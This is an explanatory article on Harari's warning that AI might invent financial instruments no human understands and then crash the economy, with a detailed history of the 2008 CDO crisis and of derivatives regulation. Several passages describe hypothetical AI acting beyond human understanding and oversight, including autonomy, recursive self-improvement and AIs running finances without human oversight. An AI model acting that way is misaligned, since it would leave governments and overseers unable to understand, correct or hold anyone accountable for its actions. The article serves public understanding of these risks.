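# Yuval Noah Harari's warning about AI-invented finance that no human understands

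## The 2023 conversation and what was said about finance

In a September 2023 conversation with the artificial intelligence (AI) entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that AI might invent financial instruments too complicated for any human to understand, earn billions of dollars with them and then bring down the world economy. Harari wrote *Sapiens*, a best-selling history of the human species, and lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He cited as a precedent the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2007-08 financial crisis, which he said almost nobody understood either. Much of his argument depends on this precedent, which he uses to argue that people have already done the same thing on a smaller scale without AI.

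A financial instrument is a contract that gives its holder a claim to future payments, such as a bond or a loan. Harari calls this a "financial device". A derivative is an instrument whose payments depend on other assets or events, such as a contract that pays out if the price of wheat passes a set level. A collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, is a security that pools loans or bonds and divides their payments into slices with different levels of risk.

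In the years before the crisis, American lenders made many mortgages to people with weak credit, and banks turned those mortgages into securities, including CDOs, and sold them to investors around the world. House prices began to fall in 2006, more borrowers defaulted, and the securities lost value. Banks could not tell how much other banks stood to lose, so from August 2007 they grew reluctant to lend to one another. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. Governments rescued many other institutions with public money, and the world economy shrank in 2009.

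### The exchange

Harari and Suleyman spoke in London on 11 September 2023, in a conversation moderated by Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist. The full recording, The Economist's *Mustafa Suleyman & Yuval Noah Harari* (2023), appeared on Harari's YouTube channel six days later, and the magazine listed its own programme, The Economist's *Yuval Noah Harari and Mustafa Suleyman on the future of AI* (2023), on 27 September. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, now ran the start-up Inflection AI and had just published *The Coming Wave*, a book about how to contain AI and other fast-spreading technologies. He was also a director on The Economist's board, as Minton Beddoes told the audience.

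The language-learning site VoiceTube has subtitles of the conversation. They don't name the speakers, but readers can mostly tell who is speaking from what is said. For example, one speaker is an economist by training, and another talks about "our company Inflection AI".

The finance passage grew out of an answer Suleyman gave at the start, when Minton Beddoes asked him to describe the world of 2028. He described what he called a modern Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the original test in 1950 to assess whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation. Suleyman wanted to test what a machine can do, by giving an AI $100,000 and three months to research a market, design a product, find a manufacturer, negotiate a price, ship the goods and collect the revenue. He thought it quite likely that within five years an AI would manage most, but not all, of this on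 its own.

About forty minutes into the recording, Harari returned to this. He said people are drawn to the scenario in which an AI creates a lethal virus and kills everybody, and he proposed a more economic one, starting from Suleyman's idea of an AI that makes money. He imagined an AI that understands the financial system better than most politicians and maybe most bankers, then recalled the financial crisis of 2007-08. He struggled to name the financial product he had in mind. In the subtitles he tries "CBO, CBU, these credit defaults" before somebody says "Exactly" and he moves on. He evidently meant the CDO, which he named without trouble in a newspaper interview two months later. "Credit defaults" sounds more like the credit default swap, a separate contract that works like insurance and pays out if a named borrower or security defaults.

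He was more definite about the history. He said that "genius mathematicians" had invented these instruments and that only a handful of such people on Wall Street understood them, "which is why nobody regulated them". He added that almost nobody saw the crash coming. Harari was saying that regulators left the instruments alone because they did not understand them, a much stronger claim than that the instruments were both obscure and unregulated.

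Harari then described the AI version, in which an AI invents a new class of instruments with mathematics so complicated and data so plentiful that no human can understand them. It makes billions, "and then it brings down the world economy", while prime ministers, presidents and finance ministers ask what is happening and no human can tell them. Harari insisted that this was not a fantasy, because human mathematicians had already shown how this could happen.

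Set out link by link, the scenario runs as follows:

1. An AI invents a new financial instrument.
2. Nobody understands it.
3. Nobody regulates it.
4. It earns billions and spreads.
5. It brings down the economy.
6. Nobody can say what is happening.

Harari did not state all six links explicitly. He did not mention regulation in the AI version, so the third link is taken from his account of 2008, and he stated it explicitly only in later interviews. The spreading in the fourth link is also an inference, but the scenario needs it because a contract that stays on one firm's books will usually ruin only that firm and its lenders. He also moved quickly past the fact that a few people did understand the instruments in 2008, by his account, while nobody does or could in the AI version.

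In the recorded version, Suleyman did not reply directly to Harari's point about finance, and neither man returned to it. Minton Beddoes remarked that it is easy to paint pictures "that make you want to jump off the nearest cliff", then turned to geopolitics and asked whether it is sensible for a country to rule out certain AI capabilities if the other side will not. Suleyman replied that the West should establish its values and stand behind them, and should not take a risk merely because a rival is taking it. He conceded that this would not stop the rival, and gave the example of lethal autonomous weapons, where negotiators at the United Nations had barely agreed on a definition.

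### What Suleyman said that bears on the scenario

Suleyman's likely answer has to be inferred from the rest of the conversation. He and Harari disagreed fundamentally about what kind of thing AI is. Harari compared its arrival to a fleet of alien spaceships that will reach Earth in five years. Suleyman called the comparison unhelpful, because an alien has agency by default, whereas AI systems would be "tools that we can apply in narrow settings". He had said earlier that capabilities do not simply emerge from a model, and that engineers try to build them in deliberately, with constraints around them. Harari replied that the systems at least potentially have agency, and that it is very hard to stop something more intelligent than you from developing it. Minton Beddoes partly agreed with Harari, saying that recent models had developed faster than their makers anticipated and that nobody can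 test for everything in advance.

Suleyman thought this a fair point and answered with the precautionary principle, which means holding back while a technology's harms are still unclear, even if that means forgoing some benefits for a while. He regarded two capabilities as too dangerous for now: autonomy and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI updates its own code, defines its own goals and acquires more resources. He said any company wanting to experiment with these should expect audits, licences and independent oversight, which he compared to the licensing of nuclear technology and to banks' "know your customer" checks. He also wanted an expert body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. It would have the power to investigate, and it would establish what AI can do and leave policy to others. He promised such a panel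 complete access to his own company.

These measures address less of Harari's scenario than they might appear to. A ban on autonomy would not stop a bank from asking a perfectly obedient model for the most profitable instrument it can design, selling the result, and starting the rest of the chain of events, with a human giving every order. Audits might stop it, depending on what the auditors examine. The tests that Suleyman described in most detail try to make a model give advice on weapons or produce racist and sexist output. A model could pass all of them and still draft a contract that its user cannot understand. The IPCC-style panel comes closest to addressing the scenario, since it could at least warn governments that models had begun to design such contracts.

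Suleyman went to Microsoft in 2024 to run its AI division, and human control has remained central to his public position. In November 2025 he announced that the company would pursue what he called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works in the service of people and stays within set limits, rather than an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. Such limits restrain a model that would otherwise escape its users' control, but they do less about the risk from a bank whose model is already under its control.

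In 2023, Harari's remedy was to create new "living institutions" that could understand fast developments in AI and react as they happen. He distrusted rigid regulation that lists what developers should and should not do. The institutions would need their own staff, money and technology, and the public's trust. He complained that only the companies that build AI really understood it, and that most governments seemed clueless. Asked whether humanity could create such institutions, he said he did not know.

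This makes sense as a lesson from 2008, because if a handful of mathematicians understand an instrument, a regulator can hire some of them. It fits the AI version badly, because no one the regulator hired could understand the instrument. A regulator could still ban any instrument its staff cannot understand. Harari favoured a blunt ban on bots that pose as people, and defended it by comparing it to the strict laws against counterfeit money, but he did not propose one for financial instruments.

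### How Harari's warning changed, 2018 to 2026

Harari had been making a related claim for years, but it was about people's ability to understand finance rather than about a crash. Life Club's *21 Lessons for the 21st Century Summary and Review* paraphrases his argument in the 2018 book that computers have already made the financial system so complicated that very few people understand it, and that as AI advances, a stage may come when no human can make sense of financial data.

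He put numbers on this in January 2020 at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, the speech as published by the Forum, Harari (2020) said that "maybe one percent" of humans understood the financial system, which he called a very generous estimate, and that in a couple of decades the number would be "exactly zero". He gave no source for the one percent, which is best read as a figure of speech. The mechanism was also different, since the speech did not describe anyone inventing financial instruments. Algorithms would decide who gets a loan and whether the central bank should raise interest rates, and people would lack the brainpower and the data to follow the reasons.

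In an undated transcript, archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari*, the AI warns of a financial crisis rather than causing one. An algorithm tells the prime minister that a huge crisis is about to happen and what the government must do, but says it cannot explain why because a human brain cannot analyse all the data. The damage is political, since the prime minister stays in office while the algorithm makes the decisions.

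The conversation with Suleyman introduced an AI that invents a financial instrument, profits from it and causes a collapse. Harari repeated most of this two months later in an interview after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, published on 10 November as The Guardian's *AI could cause ‘catastrophic’ financial crisis, says Yuval Noah Harari* (2023). He said finance was the ideal field for AI "because it's only data". He also said AI could create devices "orders of magnitude more complex than CDOs", and that no human could regulate a system that no human understands. He no longer mentioned the AI making profits. He had called the scenario apocalyptic in September, but now described it more cautiously as a catastrophic economic, social and political risk that would not be existential unless it set off wars.

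That made him more moderate than the British government, which had said a month earlier that an AI that controls and manipulates financial systems could pose an existential threat. The government's answer to Harari was still fairly conventional. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's two main financial regulators, understood the risks in their sectors and were best placed to deal with them. Harari argued that this understanding might not last, and he wanted the new AI safety institutes to hire people who knew finance.

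Harari returned to the one percent on 7 May 2024, before an audience of central bankers. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which acts as a bank for central banks, had invited him to its innovation summit, and its listing, *Yuval Noah Harari* (2024), names Cecilia Skingsley, head of the BIS Innovation Hub, as his interviewer. He asked what happens if the number of people who understand finance falls from one percent to zero, so that no president and nobody at the central bank understands it. The Sociable's *AI in the financial system could spell 'the end of democracy'* (2024) quotes his answer, which was about accountability. A large part of politics concerns the economy, and a public that can no longer understand financial decisions cannot hold anyone responsible for them. For democratic societies, he said, "this is really the end of democracy". In this version of the warning,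 the harm would occur without a crash, even if the incomprehensible system worked well and made everybody richer. His remedy was again to build good institutions.

*Nexus*, his history of information networks, came out later that year and counts financial tools among the new things that AI can create. The prologue retells Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom and cannot stop it. Harari thinks the fable, usually read as a warning never to summon powers you cannot control, wrongly blames one person's hubris, because human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. Applied to a financial crash, this argument would shift attention from the mathematician who designs an instrument to the banks and investors who adopt it. Suleyman, in his endorsement, called the book "deeply important".

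In *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (Edwards, 2024), a December 2024 interview with the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Harari said that all earlier financial devices came out of the human imagination, and that AI could now invent ones that no human is capable of understanding, "let alone regulating". He also came closer there than anywhere else to offering a mechanism for the fifth link. He said that money is a story with no objective value, and that "when people stop believing in the story, everything collapses". Harari did not connect the two remarks himself, but an instrument that nobody understands would depend on belief alone, and belief can disappear quickly.

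By 2026 Harari was talking less about financial instruments and more about who is in charge. According to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told Davos on 22 January that AI is an agent, not just a tool, a point on which Suleyman had contradicted him, and that it could create new forms of "music, medicine, and money". He pressed leaders to decide whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, which could then run companies and manage finances without human oversight. He also asked the audience to choose between a human financial adviser and an AI that had no life story or emotions but gave better advice.

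In August he spoke with Minton Beddoes again. According to a second-hand account on the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, *尤瓦爾· 赫拉利:我們正在主動把鑰匙交給AI* (2026), he said that AI will take control of finance within a decade if the present race continues, but that people can still choose otherwise. He reportedly argued that humans have moved from gold to paper money to bonds, inventing ever more sophisticated instruments of trust, until almost no one fully understands the system. AI handles it easily, he said, so people will willingly hand over the decisions. He described a future crash in which advisers tell the president that the markets are collapsing, that they don't know why, and that they must simply trust the AI's instructions.

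This last version keeps the baffled leaders of 2023 but drops the AI-made instrument. Humans have built a system they can no longer follow, and the AI gives them advice they cannot check. Mortgage securities are a precedent for the claim Harari made in front of Suleyman, that an instrument almost nobody understands can go unregulated for that reason and then wreck an economy. They are not much of a precedent for this last version.

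## How mortgage derivatives worked before 2008 and who understood them

The easiest part of a CDO to understand was how it divided its income, which takes only arithmetic. A banker could know this exactly and have no idea which loans were in the CDO, or know both and still misjudge how often the loans would fail together. Harari doesn't distinguish between these kinds of understanding when he says that only a handful of people on Wall Street understood the mortgage securities.

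### Pooling and tranching

Suppose a bank holds 100 mortgages of $1 million each, that each has a 10% chance of default, and that a borrower who defaults pays nothing. On average the pool brings in $90 million. The bank sells two claims on the pool's payments, called tranches. The senior tranche gets the first $80 million, and the junior tranche gets whatever is left. The senior tranche therefore loses money only if more than 20 borrowers default.

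If defaults are independent, this happens in about 0.08% of pools, or roughly one in 1,200. The bank has turned risky mortgages into something that looks nearly as safe as a government bond, and the junior tranche absorbs almost all the losses.

Now suppose that the borrowers share a risk. There is a 5% chance that a common shock, such as a fall in house prices, raises the default rate to 40%. Otherwise, the rate is about 8.4%. The average is still 10%, so a buyer who checks only the average won't notice the shared risk. But the senior tranche now loses money about 5% of the time, some sixty times as often as before. When it does, about 40 borrowers default, only $60 million comes in, and the tranche's holders lose about a quarter of their money.

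Getting the average default rate wrong does less harm. If defaults are independent but the true rate is 15%, the senior tranche loses money about 7% of the time, though usually only a few million dollars. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2011), the source of the 100-loan example, gives the chance of full payment in this case as roughly 99.9%, but the correct figure is about 93%.

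So the safety of a senior tranche depends mostly on default correlation, which is how much borrowers tend to default together. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) shows this with two bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, and a senior tranche that fails only if both default. The tranche fails 1% of the time if the bonds default independently and 10% of the time if they always default together, which makes it no safer than either bond.

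### CDOs built from other CDOs

In the two-bond example, the junior tranche fails if either bond defaults, which happens 19% of the time, so few cautious investors want it. But a bank can combine two of these junior tranches from separate pools and divide the result into a new senior and a new junior tranche. The new senior tranche fails only if both of the old junior tranches fail. If all the defaults are independent, this happens 3.6% of the time, so the new senior tranche appears safer than the original bonds.

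Bankers called the result a CDO-squared. Most CDOs of mortgage securities were themselves a second round of pooling and tranching, because the securities in them were already tranches of a pool of mortgages. According to figures from the rating agency Moody's cited by Coval and colleagues, the share of CDOs built from other structured securities rose from 2.6% in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

To measure how errors grow from one round to the next, Coval and colleagues simulated 40 CDOs, each holding 100 bonds. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half their money if it did. The middle tranche of each CDO absorbed losses between 6% and 12% of the pool. The researchers then pooled the 40 middle tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it at the same points. On these assumptions, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared earned AAA, the highest credit rating.

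Then they raised each bond's assumed chance of default from 5% to 7.5%. An error of that size would barely change the ratings of the bonds themselves, but the AAA tranche fell to the BBB range, near the bottom of investment grade. At 10%, it lost half its expected payoff and dropped off the rating scale. The same error reduced the expected payoff of an ordinary CDO's senior tranche by only 0.01%, so most of the fragility came from the second round. When correlation within each pool rose from 20% to 60%, the middle tranche of the CDO-squared lost a quarter of its expected payoff.

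Credit default swaps let banks build such structures without owning any loans, because selling a swap, a kind of insurance on a loan, brings in a regular premium and carries much the same risk as owning the loan. A synthetic CDO bundles these swaps, and its pool of loans is only a list in a contract. A bank no longer needed new mortgages to make another CDO, but it did need someone to buy the swaps, which would pay off if the listed loans went bad.

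### Contents too long to read

Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, estimated in his speech *Rethinking the financial network* how many pages investors had to read to know what they were buying. A prospectus for an ordinary mortgage security ran to about 200 pages. An investor in a CDO that held 150 of these securities had to read about 30,300 pages, and an investor in a CDO-squared had to read more than a billion.

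Haldane's figure of a billion pages is a harmless mistake. He multiplied the pages of the CDO prospectuses by the pages of the mortgage prospectuses when he should have added them. With 125 CDOs in the pool, his own figures come to about 3.8 million pages, which would still take more than thirty years to read at a page a minute for eight hours every working day.

Instead of reading the documents, many investors could have used Intex, a program that models each security and calculates what its tranches will pay under a given set of assumptions. *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* (Hardie and MacKenzie, 2014) describes how people in these markets used it, based on 104 interviews. One run took minutes for an ordinary mortgage security, but hours for a CDO if it included the individual loans. Analysts might therefore run a base case and perhaps three bad scenarios, although even a rough price needed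 about 100,000 runs. One interviewee never bought CDOs made of other CDOs because he believed that nobody could compute their value.

Investors also earned too little to pay for analyzing the underlying mortgages. Hardie and MacKenzie compared three actual securities, assuming that an investor put $100 million of borrowed money into the highest-yielding AAA tranche of each. The investor's yearly margin per underlying mortgage was $53.25 for the ordinary security, $1.14 for the CDO, and 7 cents for the CDO-squared. This measure is crude, since an analyst can learn a good deal from a sample of loans, but the drop is so steep that a more refined measure would hardly change the conclusion. Buyers also had little time, because banks often sold all the tranches of a new mortgage security in under four hours.

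Mathematical training gives no special advantage in understanding these securities. The information existed, and a team with enough money and time could have worked through it. Citigroup did so for its own AAA CDOs after regulators insisted in late 2007, and it took several months. Before the CDO boom, specialist investors had examined the loan records behind the riskier tranches, and buyers of the safer tranches relied on their work. CDO managers then outbid these specialists by accepting lower returns, and did much less checking. So in this respect fewer people understood mortgage securities in 2006 than ten years earlier, mostly for economic reasons.

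### Wrong assumptions about house prices and correlation

A buyer who had read everything could still have gone wrong by assuming that house prices would keep rising. In March 2007 an investment firm called First Pacific Advisors asked the rating agency Fitch about its model on a conference call. According to the firm's chief executive, quoted by Coval and colleagues, Fitch said the model assumed that prices would go on rising by a low or mid single-digit percentage a year, as they had for fifty years. The firm needed no advanced mathematics to ask what would happen if prices instead fell by 1% or 2% a year for an extended period. Fitch replied that the model would "break down completely" and that the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches.

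Correlation was harder to model. The standard tool was the Gaussian copula, a formula that journalists later blamed for the crisis. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces it to Oldrich Vasicek, who worked out an early version between 1987 and 1991, and David Li, who published the general form in 1999 and 2000. Jacques Carriere, an actuary who had once taught a course with Li, was studying with two other researchers how the death of a spouse raises the survivor's risk of dying. Li, who had also trained as an actuary, treated a company's default like a death.

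The analyst first estimates each borrower's chance of defaulting by a certain date, then turns it into a cut-off on the bell curve. For a 10% chance the cut-off is −1.28, because a tenth of the curve lies below that point. A computer then draws a random number from the bell curve for each borrower, and any number below that borrower's cut-off counts as a default. The draws are correlated, by an amount ρ, so they tend to be high or low together. The computer repeats this perhaps 100,000 times, and the analyst counts how often each tranche lost money.

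Vasicek's version needs no simulation. For a very large pool of similar loans, each with a probability of default p, the chance that the share of loans in default, L, is no greater than x is

P(L ≤ x) = N[(√(1 − ρ) · N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ]

where N is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the share of the bell curve below any point, and N⁻¹ is its inverse. With p at 10%, the chance that more than a fifth of the loans default is about 2% if ρ is 0.05 and about 12% if ρ is 0.2. Nobody could observe ρ directly, and for mortgage securities there was little history from which to estimate it.

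None of this was secret. Li's papers were public, and in 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's introduced a program that ran 100,000 scenarios on an ordinary PC in about two and a half minutes. Thousands of people could operate such a tool, but that doesn't show whether they believed in it.

Many of the people who knew the Gaussian copula best were critical of it. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports on five pre-crisis interviews in which quants, as banks call their mathematical modellers, discussed the copula. Four were critical, including some who had helped to develop it, and the fifth, the most junior, admitted that it tended to underestimate extreme events. One called it "fundamentally flawed" and agreed with people who described it as an elaborate interpolation, not a model. They specifically complained that users always had to put in a higher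 correlation for the safest tranche of a CDO, although all the tranches depend on the same loans and one correlation should explain all their prices.

They kept using the copula because everyone else did. A common model let banks agree on prices and satisfied their accountants and risk controllers. If the accountants accepted a trader's model, the trader could also book a deal's expected future profit on its first day, which mattered for bonuses. There were only five interviews, but they took place before the crash, when nobody yet had a reason to distance himself from the formula. However, they concern CDOs of company debt, and MacKenzie and Spears think simpler uses of the copula did more to cause the crisis.

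The rating agencies' treatment of mortgage CDOs was one of these simpler uses. According to Hardie and MacKenzie, the agencies treated each mortgage tranche as if it were a company's bond and assumed correlations of around 0.3. A small team at one agency modelled the underlying mortgages instead and found correlations of around 0.8, but the team was not responsible for CDOs and its experiment had no effect.

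### Prices that nobody can feasibly compute

Better reading and better assumptions would, in principle, have solved the problems described so far. Arora, two other computer scientists and the economist Markus Brunnermeier asked whether a buyer who had read every document and got every probability right could still be unable to work out what a derivative was worth.

"Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products" begins with a contrived contract. It relies on the fact that multiplying two prime numbers is easy: 7019 times 5683 is 39,888,977. Finding the two primes from their product is much harder, and for numbers thousands of digits long no known method finishes in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The seller secretly picks two huge primes and writes their 10,000-digit product into the contract, which pays out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded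 to a whole number, matches the last digit of one of the primes. A seller who picked primes ending in 3 and 7 can estimate the contract's value fairly well, but a buyer who forecasts unemployment just as accurately can't, because he cannot find the primes.

No bank would sell such a contract, so Arora and colleagues looked for the same effect in something closer to a real CDO. In their model, a seller owns many classes of loans. One class might be loans to borrowers in the same region with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", in which every loan will default. In the good classes, a loan defaults half the time. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only roughly how many to expect.

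Suppose each CDO holds 100 loans from different classes and pays in full unless more than 65 of them default. With no lemons, about 50 loans default, and the CDO fails roughly once in a thousand times. If the seller mixes the loans at random, each CDO gets only a few lemons, which hardly affect its risk. But if the seller slips 30 lemons into one CDO, an average of 65 loans default, and the CDO fails nearly half the time. The paper calls a group of CDOs loaded in this way a booby trap. The seller collects the price of a safe CDO for every one, including those in the booby trap.

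The model makes public which classes went into which CDO, so a buyer can look for suspicious patterns. The buyer can draw a dot for every class and every CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. Random mixing spreads the lines evenly. A booby trap leaves too many lines between one group of classes and one group of CDOs, a pattern computer scientists call a dense subgraph. The buyer does not know which classes to look at, and with 1,000 classes there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose a group of 20. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check them all and would never fall for the trap. The argument that real buyers can't do the same depends on a conjecture that no efficient shortcut exists.

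If the conjecture holds, disclosure does not solve the problem, because the buyer already has all the documents. An honest seller has no simple way to prove that a set of CDOs is clean. In some versions of the model, buyers cannot prove that the seller cheated even after they have lost their money. In a longer working paper of the same title, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) stress that the buyers in their model know the correct probabilities, so a bad forecast cannot explain the losses.

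The result has serious limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. *Complex Financial Products*, the commentary published with the 2011 paper, points out that the conjecture is less standard than the one that P is not equal to NP, and could be false. The model is also much simpler than any real market. In the comments under *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a blog post from CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton, a reader objected that many problems that are intractable in general are manageable at the sizes that come up in practice, and that buyers might get by with an approximate price. Boaz Barak, one of the researchers, replied that the conjecture concerns typical cases as well as the worst ones, but conceded that the team had not thoroughly studied derivatives in the actual market.

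Nobody has shown that a bank planted such a trap. According to the paper, an empirical test would be difficult, partly because there is no public record of firms' derivative trades. The paper also shows that, in its simple setting, it is possible to design derivatives that a seller cannot tamper with. It is therefore best read as a proof of what could happen. It gives a precise account, which Harari lacked, of how a seller could build a trap into a financial instrument that no buyer, however clever, could detect. But the seller in the paper understands the instrument, whereas in Harari's AI scenario no human does.

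### What insiders knew

Many banks kept large amounts of the AAA CDO tranches they had built and lost heavily on them. Hardie and MacKenzie take this as a sign that the sellers' superior knowledge was not the main problem. Sellers who had secretly filled their CDOs with bad loans should have sold all of those CDOs. Of 30 AAA-rated tranches of mortgage-related and similar CDOs that Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 had fallen to junk by mid-2008.

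Research on what insiders believed supports this. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi et al., 2008) examined what analysts wrote during the boom and found that they had a good idea of how large the losses would be if house prices fell, but thought a fall unlikely. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) looked at how managers in the securitisation business bought and sold their own homes. Managers who expected a crash would presumably have sold or held back from buying, but on average those in the study did neither. Their transactions don't show whether they could price a CDO, but are good evidence that most of them did not expect the collapse.

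Some people did doubt the product itself. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, went through the rating agencies' emails and found one from December 2006 in which a manager called the CDO market a monster and hoped that "we are all wealthy and retired by the time this house of cards falters". In another, an analyst complained that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk. The managers and analysts who wrote these emails understood enough to worry, though they were not a handful of genius mathematicians.

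The clearest case of one side knowing more than the other is a deal called Abacus. In 2010 the SEC alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson & Co., a hedge fund betting against the deal, to choose particularly bad mortgages for it. Two European banks, ABN Amro and IKB, bought tranches without knowing how Goldman had made the selection and lost almost $1 billion within a few months. Paulson had plenty of time to study the mortgages, and stood to earn far more from judging them correctly than the buyer of a safe tranche could. If the SEC's account is correct, the most important thing the buyers didn't know was who had helped pick the mortgages, a simple fact that Goldman could have disclosed and that took no mathematics to understand.

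## Whether lack of understanding explains the missing regulation and the crash

Harari said nobody regulated the mortgage instruments because almost nobody understood them. American officials argued about derivatives for more than two years before Congress decided to leave them largely unregulated. The surviving records show that most of the officials' reasons had little to do with mathematics.

### The fight over derivatives, 1998 to 2000

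The argument concerned over-the-counter derivatives, which two parties agree privately instead of trading on an exchange. The most common kind was the interest-rate swap, which lets a company that owes a variable rate pay a fixed one instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, this market developed in the 1980s without comprehensive oversight from any agency. In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a small agency that polices futures exchanges, exempted many swaps from most of its rules but kept its bans on fraud and manipulation. By mid-1997, the notional amount of three common types of contract, meaning the sum on which payments are calculated, was $28.7 trillion, two and a half times the figure at the end of 1994. The contracts themselves were worth about 3% of that, or $860 billion.

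Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, wanted to ask whether the 1993 exemptions still made sense. She raised this in April 1998 with the other members of the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of the main financial regulators. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, later published extracts from handwritten notes of the discussion in *How the Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. The note-taker is unknown and may not have recorded the exact words. In the notes, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin says the financial community is "petrified", and that he does not disagree with the substance of what Born wants but sees a better way to proceed. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, worries that regulation could suppress the business or drive it to London.

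Born went ahead and released the CFTC's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) on 7 May. It lists questions such as who should be allowed to trade swaps, what records dealers should keep and how much capital they should hold. It proposed no rules, and the agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind". The same day, Rubin, Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, chairman of the SEC, said they had "grave concerns" and questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction.

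Their one serious legal argument was that if the CFTC implied that some swaps were really futures, a party that had lost money on such a swap might try to get out of paying. American law generally banned futures contracts traded off an exchange unless the agency had exempted them. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, answered that the document left every existing exemption in force, and that her staff had looked for signs of disruption in the market and found none. She also quoted Greenspan, who had said on the day she published her questions that the market had grown up in unusually prosperous times and that nobody would know how vulnerable the whole structure was "until we have it really tested".

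So Greenspan admitted that he did not know how the market would behave in a crisis, but still opposed an official inquiry into it. Born asked for information, and her colleagues objected. In this case, the officials' ignorance was partly a result of the decision to leave derivatives alone, which reverses the order of events in Harari's account.

Sarah Rosen, a White House economic adviser, wrote that without a better justification the Treasury's position "sounds like Treasury wants to protect the traders from regulation". In September 1998 Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that had made large bets with derivatives and borrowed money, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged a $3.6 billion private rescue. Congress responded the next month by barring the CFTC from acting on derivatives for six months.

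Born left in June 1999. That November her successor joined Greenspan, Levitt and the new Treasury secretary, Lawrence Summers, in signing the President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999). They unanimously advised Congress to exclude most private financial derivatives between "sophisticated counterparties" from the law the CFTC enforced. They wanted legal certainty, more innovation and continued American leadership in the market, and they thought that clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller, could reduce risk if the law stopped obstructing them. Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in 2000. The notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from $95 trillion that year to $673 trillion in June 2008.

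The same files contain an awkward precedent for Harari's explanation. While officials were drafting a report on the hedge fund, the economist Douglas Elmendorf suggested emphasising that innovation had made the existing rules inadequate. He was not sure how much of the story this was, but called it "a convenient argument because it absolves us of regulating badly".

The 1998 debate, however, was not about mortgage CDOs. Interest-rate and currency contracts made up 98% of the market that the Working Group described, and its breakdown does not list credit derivatives. Officials were giving up powers over a market before its most dangerous products had become important. They had already decided that large firms could protect themselves, whatever products those firms later invented.

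### What the official inquiry concluded

In January 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crisis, called the 2000 law a key turning point. Born was one of its ten members, so the commission's majority was hardly neutral about that law. But most of the failures the majority lists have nothing to do with derivatives law. The Federal Reserve could have set prudent standards for mortgage lending, and the SEC could have made the big investment banks hold more capital. The majority wrote that regulators "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Regulators did not need to understand CDOs to ban lending to people who could not repay, and such a ban would have improved the loans inside the CDOs.

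The majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable and came from human action and inaction, not from "computer models gone haywire". But it also found that officials did not clearly understand the system they oversaw, and that they thought risk had been spread widely when a few large institutions held much of it. The report attributed this largely to hidden markets. Regulators could have seen more of those markets by requiring firms to report their trades.

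Four members dissented. Three of them, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, argued in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis* that the majority had mixed essential causes with a general list of bad events. They argued that Greenspan's dislike of regulation could not be the main explanation, because Britain, Spain and Ireland also had housing bubbles and large banks failed in countries with different and often stricter rules. Their own account starts with cheap foreign capital and a credit bubble on both sides of the Atlantic. The fourth dissenter, Wallison, blamed American housing policy for encouraging 27 million risky loans. The majority replied that mortgages bought or guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored housing companies, had defaulted much less often than those that Wall Street packaged.

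The European comparison seriously weakens the case for blaming the 2000 law. It does little to support Harari's argument, though European supervisors may not have understood what their banks were buying. The commissioners disagreed about almost everything else, but none of these accounts makes difficult mathematics the main cause.

### The people who gave warnings

Harari's claim that almost nobody saw the crash coming is closer to the truth, at least for the people in charge. In the summer of 2007, Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, and Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson said publicly that the trouble in subprime mortgages would be contained. But several prominent people had described the danger years earlier.

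One was the investor Warren Buffett, who called derivatives "financial weapons of mass destruction" in his annual letter of March 2003. *Derivatives are “time bombs”, warns Buffett* quotes his reasoning that credit risk had become concentrated in a few dealers who also traded heavily with one another, so the troubles of one "could quickly infect the others". Buffett had inherited a derivatives dealer when he bought an insurance company, and had tried and failed to sell the dealer. The Seattle Times' *Derivatives divide financial sages Greenspan, Buffet* (2003) contrasted his warning with Greenspan's view that derivatives had made a crisis less likely.

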